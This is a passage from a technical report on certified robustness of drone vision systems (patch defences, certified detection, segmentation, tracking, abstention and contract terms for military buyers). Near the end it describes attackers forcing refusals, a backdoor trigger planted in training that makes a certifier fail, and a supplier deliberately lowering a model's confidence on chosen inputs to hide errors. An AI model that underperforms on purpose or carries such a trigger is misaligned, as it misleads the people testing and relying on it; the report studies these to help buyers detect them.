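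Whether a buyer can treat the ground as flat depends mainly on altitude. If a drone at height H moves sideways by a distance s, the roof of a truck of height h appears to shift across the ground by about

s·h / (H − h)

For a truck 3 metres high and a camera movement of 10 metres, the shift is 3 centimetres at an altitude of 1,000 metres but 64 centimetres at 50 metres. The assumption is therefore reasonable for high-altitude surveillance but poor for a low-flying drone. If the camera turns without moving, the formula is exact for any scene.

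### How PatchCleanser removes a patch

A patch attacker can set the pixels in one area of a picture to anything but cannot change the rest. A defender who knew the patch's location could therefore defeat the attack by hiding the patch. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) showed in *PatchCleanser* how to do this without knowing the location.

The defence needs a set of masks, blank squares that together leave no hiding place: wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers all of it. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, the standard set has 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels in a six-by-six grid. The defence then works in three steps:

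1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the dissenting label survives all of these, the defence returns it.
3. If no dissenting label survives, it returns the majority label.

The proof holds for a test picture if the classifier labels the unpatched picture correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that makes 666 combinations.

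This is enough because at least one mask completely hides any patch an attacker adds to such a picture. The masked image is then the same as if the original had been masked, so the classifier labels it correctly. The 36 labels therefore cannot all agree on a wrong answer. The second step rejects any wrong dissenting label, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the picture whose first mask hides the patch is a dissenter and keeps its correct label under every second mask, so the defence returns that label before it reaches the third step.

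The method works with any classifier and costs little accuracy on clean pictures. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues kept about 84 per cent, less than one percentage point below the undefended model. Their certified accuracy depends on what the attacker may use:

| Patch the attacker may place anywhere | Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4 |
| One square, 2% | 62.1 |
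| One square, 3% | 59.0 |
| One square, 8% | 46.1 |
| One square, 25% | 20.5 |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8 |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8 |

The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images, on which the figure for a single 1 per cent square was 68.2. Letting the attacker choose the rectangle freely or add a second patch therefore lowered that figure by about 20 percentage points.

### Newer patch certificates

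*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label classifiers. Later that year, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, of 77.6, 75.5 and 74.0 per cent for patches covering 1, 2 and 3 per cent of the image. Its defence applies only one round of masks, arranged so that several of them (six in the main tests) cover any patch.

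A buyer should not accept these figures as certificates without a further proof. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover the patch, and none shows that the vote must give the right label once the patch is covered. When the labels disagree, the defence looks for one that appears exactly six times. An attacker could design a patch so that a seventh masked picture also gets the right label. The vote would then go to the majority label, which the attacker may control.

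Other defences guarantee only that they will detect an attack, so any patch that changes the label will trigger a warning, which is easier to prove. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 73.6 per cent certified accuracy for a 2 per cent patch on a standard ImageNet classifier, compared with at most 57.8 per cent for earlier detection methods. But an opponent can use these warnings to disable the drone, as it can with a runtime monitor's refusals.

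PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the correct label, so a laboratory can compute it in an acceptance test but a drone cannot in flight. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the model's own label instead does not solve the problem. If a patch has changed the label of a certifiable picture, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, which disagrees with the model's label, and the check fails. The paper's method uses up to four masks at once and can certify the original label of a picture that already carries a patch. Its certified accuracy on patched ImageNet pictures is 35.1 per cent for a 16-pixel patch, which covers only 0.5 per cent of the picture.

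### Small targets and measured attacks

Masks meant to cover an adversarial patch can also hide the target. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image. With ordinary classifiers, it certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of 2,000 test images. One mask could cover the digits on a speed-limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the classifiers on masked signs raised certified accuracy to between 53.5 and 60.0 per cent.

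The problem is worse for aerial pictures. A 64 by 64 pixel mask placed over a truck that covers 20 by 10 pixels hides all of it, leaving the classifier only the surroundings to work from. A supplier could first crop the picture so that the truck fills most of it, but the detector that finds the truck would need its own proof.

In the traffic-sign study, the better of the two retrained classifiers had a certified accuracy of 60.0 per cent and classified 85.7 per cent of the images correctly under patch attack. The second figure is probably too high, because Saxena and colleagues designed each patch to fool the classifier without PatchCleanser's masks. Adding PatchCleanser to an ordinary classifier lowered accuracy under attack from 76.6 to 74.6 per cent, so a buyer would need to specify the retraining as well as the defence.

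All of these patches were digital. No published study appears to certify a classifier against patches and then attack the same classifier with printed ones outdoors. Patches often work less well outdoors, so accuracy could well be higher than in the digital test. But outdoor conditions also change the rest of the image, and PatchCleanser's proof assumes that everything outside the patch stays the same.

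### Assumptions a buyer can defend

| Proof | What it assumes | Evidence a buyer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | The same change at every pixel, within a stated range | Exposure limits of the camera and light readings from the mission area |
| Blur | Gaussian blur of the whole picture, up to a stated width | Lens and vibration tests |
| Rotation and scaling | The whole picture turns or changes size within a stated range | Limits of the camera mount and of the drone's altitude |
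| Camera motion | A flat scene, a known lens and nothing blocking the view | Flight plans and lens calibration |
| PatchCleanser | A stated number of patches of limited size and known shape, with no other change | Control over who can reach the object |

The buyer can measure most of the limits on lighting and motion, because they depend on its own drone and the weather. These certificates are therefore good evidence of ordinary reliability. They are weaker evidence of security, because an enemy can choose an attack that the certificates don't cover.

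Stickers fit the patch proof best, but the buyer must convert its pixel limit into metres. A printed square one metre wide stays within 32 pixels if the 224-pixel picture shows at least 7 metres of ground, or about 10 metres if the square may lie at an angle. If the picture shows less ground than this, the certificate no longer applies. The limit on the number of patches is easiest to defend for objects that the buyer's own troops inspect, such as markers on a landing pad, since an enemy crew can put as many patches as it likes on its own truck.

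The proofs described here can cover an even haze, but not a real smokescreen, which is thicker in some places than in others. An even haze that lets through 60 per cent of the light from the scene and adds a pale grey turns a pixel value x into 0.6x + 0.32. This 40 per cent loss of contrast and brightness shift of 0.32 lie within the range for which Li and colleagues certified 61.4 per cent of photographs.

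None of these proofs applies to camouflage nets. A net can cover the whole truck, so a patch proof that allowed for nets would need masks that also hide the truck.

A decoy such as an inflatable truck is a new object whose correct label is "decoy", rather than an altered image of a real truck. If the classifier calls it a truck, a rotation or brightness certificate guarantees only that it will keep doing so when the camera tilts or the light changes. Testers therefore have to use decoys in trials to find out whether the classifier recognizes them.

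## Proofs for detection, segmentation and tracking

A classifier can label a truck only after something else has found it, so drones rely on detectors that draw a labelled box around each object, segmentation models that label every pixel, and trackers that follow an object from frame to frame.

A majority vote over noisy copies does not work for bounding boxes. A detector might put a truck's left edge at 100.3 pixels in one copy and at 100.7 in the next, so no single value is likely to win a majority even though every copy shows the truck. Voting on the whole list of boxes is worse, because a single box that appears in some copies but not others makes the lists differ.

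Averaging the copies gives an answer but a very weak guarantee. Suppose a picture is 640 pixels wide, the average position of an edge is 320, the noise level σ is 0.25 and the attack has an ℓ2 length of 0.36. The standard bound on the average places the edge between 48 and 592. The bound is this loose because the average can be the same whether or not the copies agreed.

### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the average with the median and obtained the first certified defence for object detectors. Their proof turns a question about numbers back into a vote. Pick any position t and count the share of noisy copies that put the edge to the left of t. Each copy answers yes or no, so the usual smoothing argument applies, and an attack of length ε can move a share p no further than

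Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± ε/σ)

Half of the noisy outputs lie below the median, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so after the attack the median must still lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original noisy outputs.

With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the limits are about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, or roughly the 150th and 1,850th of the sorted values from 2,000 copies. Chiang and colleagues wanted 99.999 per cent confidence in each limit, which moves them to roughly the 100th and 1,900th values. If those values are 98 and 103, no attack of size ε can move the edge outside that range.

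The method does this for all four edges and treats the label as a fifth number, which counts as certified only if its upper and lower limits are equal. It then looks for the box within the limits that has the lowest intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The detection is certified if the lowest IoU is above 0.5.

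This test is much harder to pass for small targets. Suppose the median box is exactly right but the limits allow each edge to move by up to 2 pixels. For a truck of 200 by 100 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.94. For a truck of 20 by 10 pixels, the worst box is 16 by 6 and the IoU is 0.48, so the certificate fails.

### Matching boxes across noisy copies

The percentiles make sense only if the same entry in each list refers to the same object. Detectors return lists of varying length in no fixed order, so the first box may be a truck in one copy and a bus in the next. Chiang and colleagues sorted the boxes by location and grouped them by label and by cell in a three-by-three grid, so an extra box in one group does not disturb the other groups. They also removed most of the noise from each copy before running the detector.

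Each step helped, but the results remained poor. Chiang and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a popular detector, on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. Without an attack, the ordinary detector scored 48.7 per cent and the best smoothed version scored 32.0 per cent. The smoothed version's certified score was 4.2 per cent.

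The next table separates the two kinds of error for the first 500 images. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. The detector reported only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.8.

| Attack length ε | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3 | 16.1 |
| 0.10, certified | 63.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.25, certified | 41.4 | 10.8 |
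| 0.36, certified | 28.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.50, certified | 15.8 | 6.8 |

Certified precision falls faster because the calculation must count every extra box an attacker might cause. On all 5,000 test images, lowering the minimum confidence score for a box from 0.8 to 0.1 raised recall without an attack from 20.9 to 37.9 per cent, but certified recall rose only from 11.4 to 14.7 per cent, and certified precision fell to 10.1 per cent.

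The smoothed detector is probably more robust than these figures indicate. A standard attack within the 0.36 limit lowered its recall by only 1.1 per cent. But the attack took just 20 steps and estimated the direction of each from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might lower recall further.

### Newer certified detectors

Six years later, *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for detection as "still at an early stage". One obstacle is non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector keeps its highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it. A tiny shift in two scores can change which box the detector keeps.

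Deterministic proofs mostly avoid non-maximum suppression. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses interval bounds to calculate the worst-case intersection over union (IoU) for a single box around a runway, and leaves non-maximum suppression to future work. Lébé and colleagues also cite a 2025 runway detector, a modified YOLOv2 trained with interval bounds on 128-by-128-pixel crops.

The 2025 verification competition included an even smaller version of YOLOv2, which takes 52 by 52 pixel images and outputs 845 candidate boxes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the property being verified holds if at least one box still detects the object with enough confidence. This is close to a guarantee that the detector will not miss the object, but it applies to the candidate boxes before any suppression and does not limit the number of false boxes.

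Lébé and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of most of a detector, but not of the part that places the boxes, so their model has no certificate. It still withstood attacks better than a standard detector. On simulated runway approaches, an attack of ℓ2 length 1.0, designed to make the detector miss objects, cut the standard model's average precision from 95.1 to 16.0 per cent and the constrained model's from 94.8 to 47.7 per cent. The images measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so an attack of that length, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about a seventh of one grey level. For now, a buyer may gain more from a detector like this, tested by a red team, than from one with a certified recall of 9 per cent.

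### Patches that hide an object

Certificates against patches are stronger. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against a printed patch that makes a detector miss an object. Unlike PatchCleanser's double masking, it works when the patch's size is unknown.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. It blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked pictures, and runs an ordinary detector on all of them. If a patch lies wholly to the left of a line, blanking out the left side removes it, and the detector can look for the truck in what remains.

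The same truck may now have dozens of boxes. A pruning step therefore deletes a box from a masked picture if more than 60 per cent of it lies inside a box with the same label from the full picture. An attacker could try to create a large false box so that this step deletes a true one.

ObjectSeeker's certificate accounts for false boxes that delete correct ones. Suppose the detector finds a box of 100 pixels in a masked picture, and 70 of them lie on the truck. A false box must cover more than 60 of the 100 pixels to delete it. Only 30 lie off the truck, so the false box must cover more than 30 pixels of the truck. Whether or not the false box deletes the correct one, a box labelled "truck" still touches the truck. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if this argument holds for every possible patch position.

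The table shows the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues certified against one square patch covering 1 per cent of the picture. They set the detector so that, without an attack, it finds 80 per cent of the objects in Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and 60 per cent of those in COCO.

| Where the patch may lie | Pascal VOC (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of the picture away from the object | 68.0 | 34.9 |
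| Closer, but not on the object | 55.2 | 24.8 |
| On the object | 22.5 | 11.7 |

The defence lowered average precision on unaltered pictures by only about one percentage point. But an enemy crew will put the patch on its own truck, so the bottom row is the relevant one. *AdROD* (2026) tested digital patches on driving scenes and also found ObjectSeeker less effective when the patch overlapped the target. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) has the same weakness in a related task, verifying the positions of marked points on aircraft. Its success rate falls quickly as more foreign objects overlap the aircraft.

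By default, ObjectSeeker's certificate counts an object as detected if a box touches any part of it. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, the figures for patches on the object dropped sharply. The certificate also doesn't rule out patches that make the detector report trucks that aren't there, which could waste missiles or an analyst's time.

### Certifying a picture pixel by pixel

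Segmentation assigns a label to each pixel, so a majority vote works again. But a street scene of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels needs about 2.1 million votes. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, take all the votes from the same noisy copies of the picture. The model labels a pixel only if the evidence shows that its true vote share exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains on that pixel, so one unstable pixel cannot invalidate the certificate for the rest. Every labelled pixel has the same ℓ2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

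If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, a single picture could contain about 2,100 wrong certificates. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted failure probability by the number of pixels. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs 89 matching votes when tested alone and 98 after the correction.

Fischer and colleagues used the Holm correction, which is less wasteful. It sorts the pixels from the strongest evidence to the weakest, then divides the allowed failure probability by the number of pixels still to be tested, so each test is less strict than the last. It stops at the first pixel that fails and abstains on that pixel and all the remaining ones. Every certificate in the picture is then valid with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

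On 100 pictures from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, an ordinary model labelled 97 per cent of pixels correctly. The certified model labelled 88 per cent correctly and abstained on 11 per cent at a radius of 0.17. For a radius of 0.82, Fischer and colleagues shrank the pictures to a quarter of their width and height, which removes some of the noise. The model then labelled 77 per cent of pixels correctly and abstained on 20 per cent.

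These figures are far better than those for boxes, but large areas such as road and sky can dominate a count of pixels. Mean IoU, which weights every class equally, fell from 81 per cent for the ordinary model to 59 per cent at the radius of 0.17. The model tends to abstain where classes meet, and more than half the pixels of a 20 by 10 pixel truck lie within two pixels of its outline. It could abstain on the whole truck and lose only 0.01 per cent of its pixel accuracy. A contract should therefore require certified accuracy on the pixels of real targets and count abstained pixels as misses.

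Some of those pixels could be certified with a coarser label. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) arranges classes in a hierarchy, so that a model could certify "vehicle" where it cannot certify "truck". *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies the pixel-wise guarantee to maps of the pixels that most influenced a classifier. An analyst could use such a map to check whether the label depended on the truck or on the road beneath it.

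### Denoised smoothing beyond classification

Diffusion denoisers greatly improved certified classification, so a supplier might propose them for other tasks. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) applied a denoiser at a low and a high noise level to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and measured its performance on four tasks. The next table gives the results for the smallest version of DINOv2 on unattacked images.

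| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| Segmentation, mean IoU (%) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 61.3 |
| Image retrieval, average precision (%) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

At high noise, classification loses 15 per cent of its original score, segmentation 23 per cent and retrieval 27 per cent, while the depth error grows by 44 per cent. Classification results therefore understate how much this defence would degrade a system that has to locate things. In one picture, the denoiser removed a boat and the segmentation map was empty, so a naval drone with this defence could lose a target without any enemy action.

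High noise protected the model against all three attacks in the study, but with low noise, classification accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent under projected gradient descent and to 2.2 per cent under a stronger attack that randomly transforms the picture at each step. Belousov and colleagues measured these results but did not calculate certified radii, and did not test detection or tracking.

### Tracking

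Many trackers search for the target near its last known position. If an attack shifts the bounding box in one frame, the tracker crops the wrong part of the next frame, and the target may lie outside the crop. The certificate for that next frame is computed for the correct crop, and moving the crop changes the input by far more than any certified radius. Certifying each frame separately therefore does not certify the whole track.

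A tracker that runs a detector on each full frame avoids this problem because it computes every box afresh. It still has to decide which box belongs to which truck. If two trucks pass close together, a shift within the certified limits could make the tracker swap them and follow the wrong one.

In principle, a laboratory could smooth the whole tracker by adding noise to every frame of a video and taking the median of the final positions over many runs. But the radius would then cover the total change to the video. If an attacker altered all 300 frames of a ten-second video equally, a radius of 0.36 would cover a change of only 0.36/√300, or about 0.02, per frame.

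Very little has been published on certified tracking, and no published proof appears to cover a tracker's output over a whole video against deliberate changes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) cites a 2022 paper on "PAC" (probably approximately correct) guarantees for detecting and tracking several objects. Such guarantees limit the error rate on new data that resemble the calibration data, but an attacker's images do not resemble those data. In the related field of predicting where road users will move, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) found that smoothing consistently reduced errors under attack, but left certified guarantees to future work.

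Test results suggest that a tracker should reject sudden jumps. *Learning From a Steady Hand* (2026), a study of instrument tracking under a microscope, compared three trackers under attack. The one that filtered out implausible positions kept 94.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.8 per cent for a standard neural tracker and 78.4 per cent for one that did not reject outliers effectively. An attacker might still get past such a filter by shifting the box gradually. If the filter allows jumps of 10 pixels, an attack that adds 2 pixels of error per frame could pull the box 100 pixels off target in 50 frames.

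### Clauses for boxes, masks and tracks

A contract clause on certified detection needs a minimum certified recall on the government's own images, a limit on false alarms and a statement of how much of the target the bounding box must cover. If the clause required only that no certified object vanish under attack, any supplier with a sound proof could meet it, even one that certifies no objects, because the proof already guarantees that certified objects cannot vanish within the threat model.

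| What the buyer wants | Possible certified clause | Red-team measure |
|---|---|---|
| The truck does not vanish | Minimum certified recall against one patch of a stated size, anywhere in the picture | Missed trucks per pass |
| The box stays on the truck | Minimum certified recall and precision at a stated ℓ2 length and IoU | Position error under attack |
| The mask covers the truck | Minimum share of truck pixels certified with the correct label | Share of truck pixels that the model mislabels |
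| The track holds | None available yet | Share of each pass before the tracker loses the truck |

The tracking measure follows *Is First Person Vision Challenging for Object Tracking?* (2021), which describes robustness as the fraction of a video that a tracker follows correctly before it fails. That fraction depends on how much overlap (IoU) counts as success, so the contract has to specify the required IoU.

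Certified recall is measured on single frames, but a commander needs to know whether an object will be detected at some point during a pass. If a drone films each truck in 50 frames and needs to report it only once, one certified frame guarantees a detection on that pass, provided the attack stays within the stated limits. A certified recall of 22.5 per cent per frame could therefore guarantee detection on nearly every pass, or on only 22.5 per cent of passes if all the certified frames show the same few trucks. A supplier should report the share of passes with at least one certified frame, which a laboratory can calculate from recorded flights.

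If a task needs the truck in every frame, every frame of a pass must be certified. At most 22.5 per cent of passes can meet that standard, and the true share is probably much lower. However, the drone may still detect the truck in an uncertified frame, so a red team could find that it holds its target on most passes. For tracking, the contract should use the rate measured by the red team.

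## Abstention and confidence levels as contract terms

A smoothing certificate for a label, a box or a pixel comes from a sample of noisy copies of the input, so an unlucky sample can produce a wrong certificate. The classifier can also abstain. The supplier will choose the settings that determine how often each happens unless the contract specifies them.

### Certifying a picture and labelling it

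Cohen and colleagues give separate procedures for certifying an image and for labelling it. Certification uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label and 100,000 fresh ones to confirm that the label has a majority. The label may have won the first round partly by luck, so reusing those copies would overstate its share. If the guess is bad, the label nearly always fails to show a majority in the second round, and the procedure abstains instead of issuing a false certificate.

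The labelling procedure needs less computation but gives no radius. It takes one sample and tests whether the two most common labels could be equally likely. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and all the votes going to two labels, it returns a label only if the split is at least 67 to 33. The chance that it returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true majority label is at most α.

A drone would normally use the labelling procedure in flight. The theorem concerns an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so using fewer copies on the drone does not shrink the radii from the acceptance test, but it does make the drone abstain more often. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 per cent of unaltered pictures with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. The share it labelled correctly rose only from 65 to 69 per cent, because it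 would have mislabelled most of the pictures it abstained on.

### How the number of copies caps the radius

As the constant classifier example showed, even a unanimous vote of n copies certifies a radius of only σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The radius is capped because a label with a true share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so a unanimous vote rules out only the shares for which pⁿ is below α.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound after a unanimous vote, α = 0.001 | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.25 |
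|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 0.95 |

A contract can therefore accidentally require a radius that no model can reach. With σ = 0.25, no model can be certified at a radius of 1.0 from 100,000 copies, and a runtime monitor that draws 100 copies and requires a radius of 0.5 would reject every picture. Each extra copy also requires another run of the model, which matters most on the drone.

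### What α promises

For any one picture, α limits the chance that the noise will produce a wrong certificate, but it does not limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. If a laboratory tested 10,000 pictures at α = 0.001 and none was truly robust at the required radius, it could expect up to ten certificates, all of them wrong.

Certifying more pictures also creates more chances for a wrong certificate. A drone that certified 30 frames a second would certify 108,000 in an hour. With α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates could be as high as 108.

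The real number at a fixed radius would probably be much lower, because only pictures very close to the threshold have a serious chance of passing by luck. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires a true share of 97.7 per cent. A picture with a true share of 97.6 per cent has less than one chance in ten million of passing when tested on 100,000 copies.

A buyer who wants more assurance can demand a smaller α with little reduction in the certified radius. Dividing α by 108,000 would hold the chance of even one wrong certificate in the hour to 0.1 per cent. Dividing it by 10,000 would lower the cap on the radius for 100,000 copies only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ, and would lower the radius in the earlier example, with 99,000 matching votes and σ = 0.5, from 1.14 to 1.13. Dividing by 108,000 instead would hardly lower the cap further.

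The guarantee covers a single test of each picture. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that a laboratory that finds 100,000 copies too few has already used up its allowed error probability, α, and cannot simply test again. If a supplier reran the test 1,000 times on a picture just below the threshold, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 63 per cent.

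Voráček's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. In one version, the laboratory checks the votes after 2, 4, 8, ..., 2ᵏ copies and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th check. These probabilities sum to at most α, so the laboratory can stop early on clear cases and continue on close ones.

The noise must also be unpredictable. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the system draws new noise for every query and that the attacker does not know it in advance. If every drone reused one stored set of noise patterns, an opponent who captured a drone could design images that fool the system under those patterns.

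### Small test sets and changed conditions

Sampling noise is usually the smallest uncertainty in a certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, based on 500 images. They also proved a formula that allows for wrong certificates, which puts the true certified accuracy on those images at 48 per cent or more, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

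The choice of pictures matters more. Another random 500 could easily give a different result. For a result near 50 per cent, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 4 points either way. Drawing more noisy copies of each picture does not reduce this margin. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 9,600 pictures.

Neither calculation covers a change in conditions. Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 60 per cent on summer pictures and 10 per cent on pictures with snow. If a fifth of the pictures in the field show snow, its certified accuracy there is 50 per cent, however many summer pictures the laboratory tested. The buyer has to collect suitable pictures and test again when the mission changes.

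### Guarantees for each picture and on average

The smoothing guarantee applies to each picture separately, so the chance of a wrong certificate is at most α whichever picture an enemy presents. Some faster methods guarantee this only on average.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a check that needs little computation. They calibrate the check on pictures from the expected population and limit the share of all future pictures that it approves even though an attack has changed the label. In their ImageNet test, this limit is 5 per cent. They state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular picture, category or subgroup. If trucks appear in 5 per cent of a drone's pictures, the check could be wrong about every truck and still stay within the limit.

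Park and colleagues train a second network, a surrogate, to estimate the vote share in a single run. Their guarantee is also an average over pictures from the test population, and an attacker's altered picture does not come from that population. The certified radius applies to the slow smoothed classifier, so it does not prove that the surrogate's own label would stay the same under attack. A contract that accepts either method should state that the guarantee holds only on average and require separate calibration for the categories that matter.

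### Probably approximately global robustness

An ordinary certificate covers only the pictures in the test set. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) extends the results of local checks to new pictures from the same population.

A tester draws pictures at random and records two numbers for each: the model's confidence in its label, and the distance to the nearest change that alters the label. An attack or a verifier estimates that distance. The tester then looks for a confidence κ and a distance ρ such that no picture in the sample has a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

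P(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min

Here p_min is a minimum share of pictures that reach confidence κ. The proof uses the fact that a large enough random sample will very probably include a picture from every region of the confidence-distance plane that has probability ε or more. When it does, any region with no sampled pictures has probability below ε.

The required sample does not grow with the image size, the number of categories or the size of the model, because only two numbers per picture matter. Still, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, Blohm and colleagues needed 989,534 pictures for a bound of 1 per cent and 31,635 for a bound of 5 per cent.

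Those samples let the tester choose κ and ρ after seeing the results. If the contract fixes both beforehand, the test needs far fewer samples. If the tester randomly chooses 459 pictures that the model classifies confidently and all of them pass, the tester can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate among such pictures is below 1 per cent.

As with PROSAC, a result based on one attack does not cover stronger attacks. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier only on handwritten-digit classifiers, which had up to 663,000 parameters, and used an attack on networks with up to 9.5 million. The results on unseen pictures agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials. The researchers suspect that many of the 19 exceptions occurred because they had approximated new pictures by adding noise to existing ones.

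They also calculated how a change in the population affects the bound. If the probability of any set of pictures can differ by up to Λ between the test and the field, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). For the larger sample, ε is 0.0001 and p_min is 0.01, so a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1 to 12 per cent. At a Λ of 0.005, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless.

"Global" therefore means most pictures from a stated population. An enemy who chooses where to park a truck may be able to pick one of the rare scenes where the model is fragile.

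### Refusals and what happens next

A system that checks every picture must sometimes refuse to label one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains that any useful classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels, and no certificate can cover those inputs. The paper adds "abstain" as an extra label and requires that any two inputs within a set distance receive the same label unless at least one is labeled "abstain". A contract that allowed no refusals would rule out this kind of protection.

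Certified accuracy should count an abstention as a failure. Suppose a model certifies the correct label for 300 of 1,000 pictures, certifies a wrong label for 100 and abstains on 600. Its certified accuracy is 30 per cent, but a supplier who left out the abstentions could report 75 per cent. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that hiding abstentions would overstate a certified guarantee. Its attack tests require the model to return a label every time, since otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained. A buyer's red team should report wrong labels and abstentions separately, because a drone that always abstained would produce no wrong labels.

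The cost of a refusal depends on what the system does next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide the options into those that give a worse answer, such as switching to a simpler model, and those that take more time or resources, such as asking a person. If the system refuses a share a of its inputs, its average usefulness and cost are

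usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback

cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

A high refusal rate can therefore overwhelm the fallback, as with the analyst in the runtime-monitor example, who could review only 20 pictures an hour. A delay may be tolerable for a surveillance drone, but an air defence system with seconds to respond may have no useful fallback.

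### How an attacker forces refusals

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force refusals with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the correct label keeps its majority, but a small sample cannot confirm a majority as narrow as 51 per cent.

The smoothing formula for the label's share after an attack can be used to estimate how easily an attacker can cause refusals within the certified radius. If a picture only just earns a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, a drone that draws 1,000 copies will still answer at least 99 per cent of the time for changes of up to about 0.44. With 100 copies, that limit falls to about 0.32. For changes between the limit and 0.5, an attacker still cannot expect a wrong label but may well get a refusal.

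Refusal rates on ordinary pictures do not reveal this weakness. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule maintenance. The monitor limits average refusals on unaltered data, but an attacker who controlled the sensor readings forced refusals on 96 to 99 per cent of queries. Operators can at least notice such an attack because it pushes the refusal rate far above the normal range, so the drone should raise an alarm when its rate jumps.

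An attacker can also plant the weakness during training. Lorenz and colleagues trained a digit classifier whose predictions were certified on 97.1 per cent of ordinary pictures at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02. When they added a small white square to a corner of each picture, the share fell to 14.6 per cent. An acceptance test on ordinary pictures would not have revealed this weakness.

A supplier may have reasons to make its model refuse some inputs deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's owner can lower its confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its labels accurate. The paper's example is a lender that hides discrimination by treating cases as "uncertain", but a drone supplier could use the same method to avoid blame for errors at night. If night images make up a tenth of the test, a model could refuse 40 per cent of them and add only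 4 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Rabanser and colleagues propose comparing the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy on reference data that include the suspect inputs. A simpler safeguard is for the contract to cap the refusal rate separately for each category and lighting condition.

### A model clause

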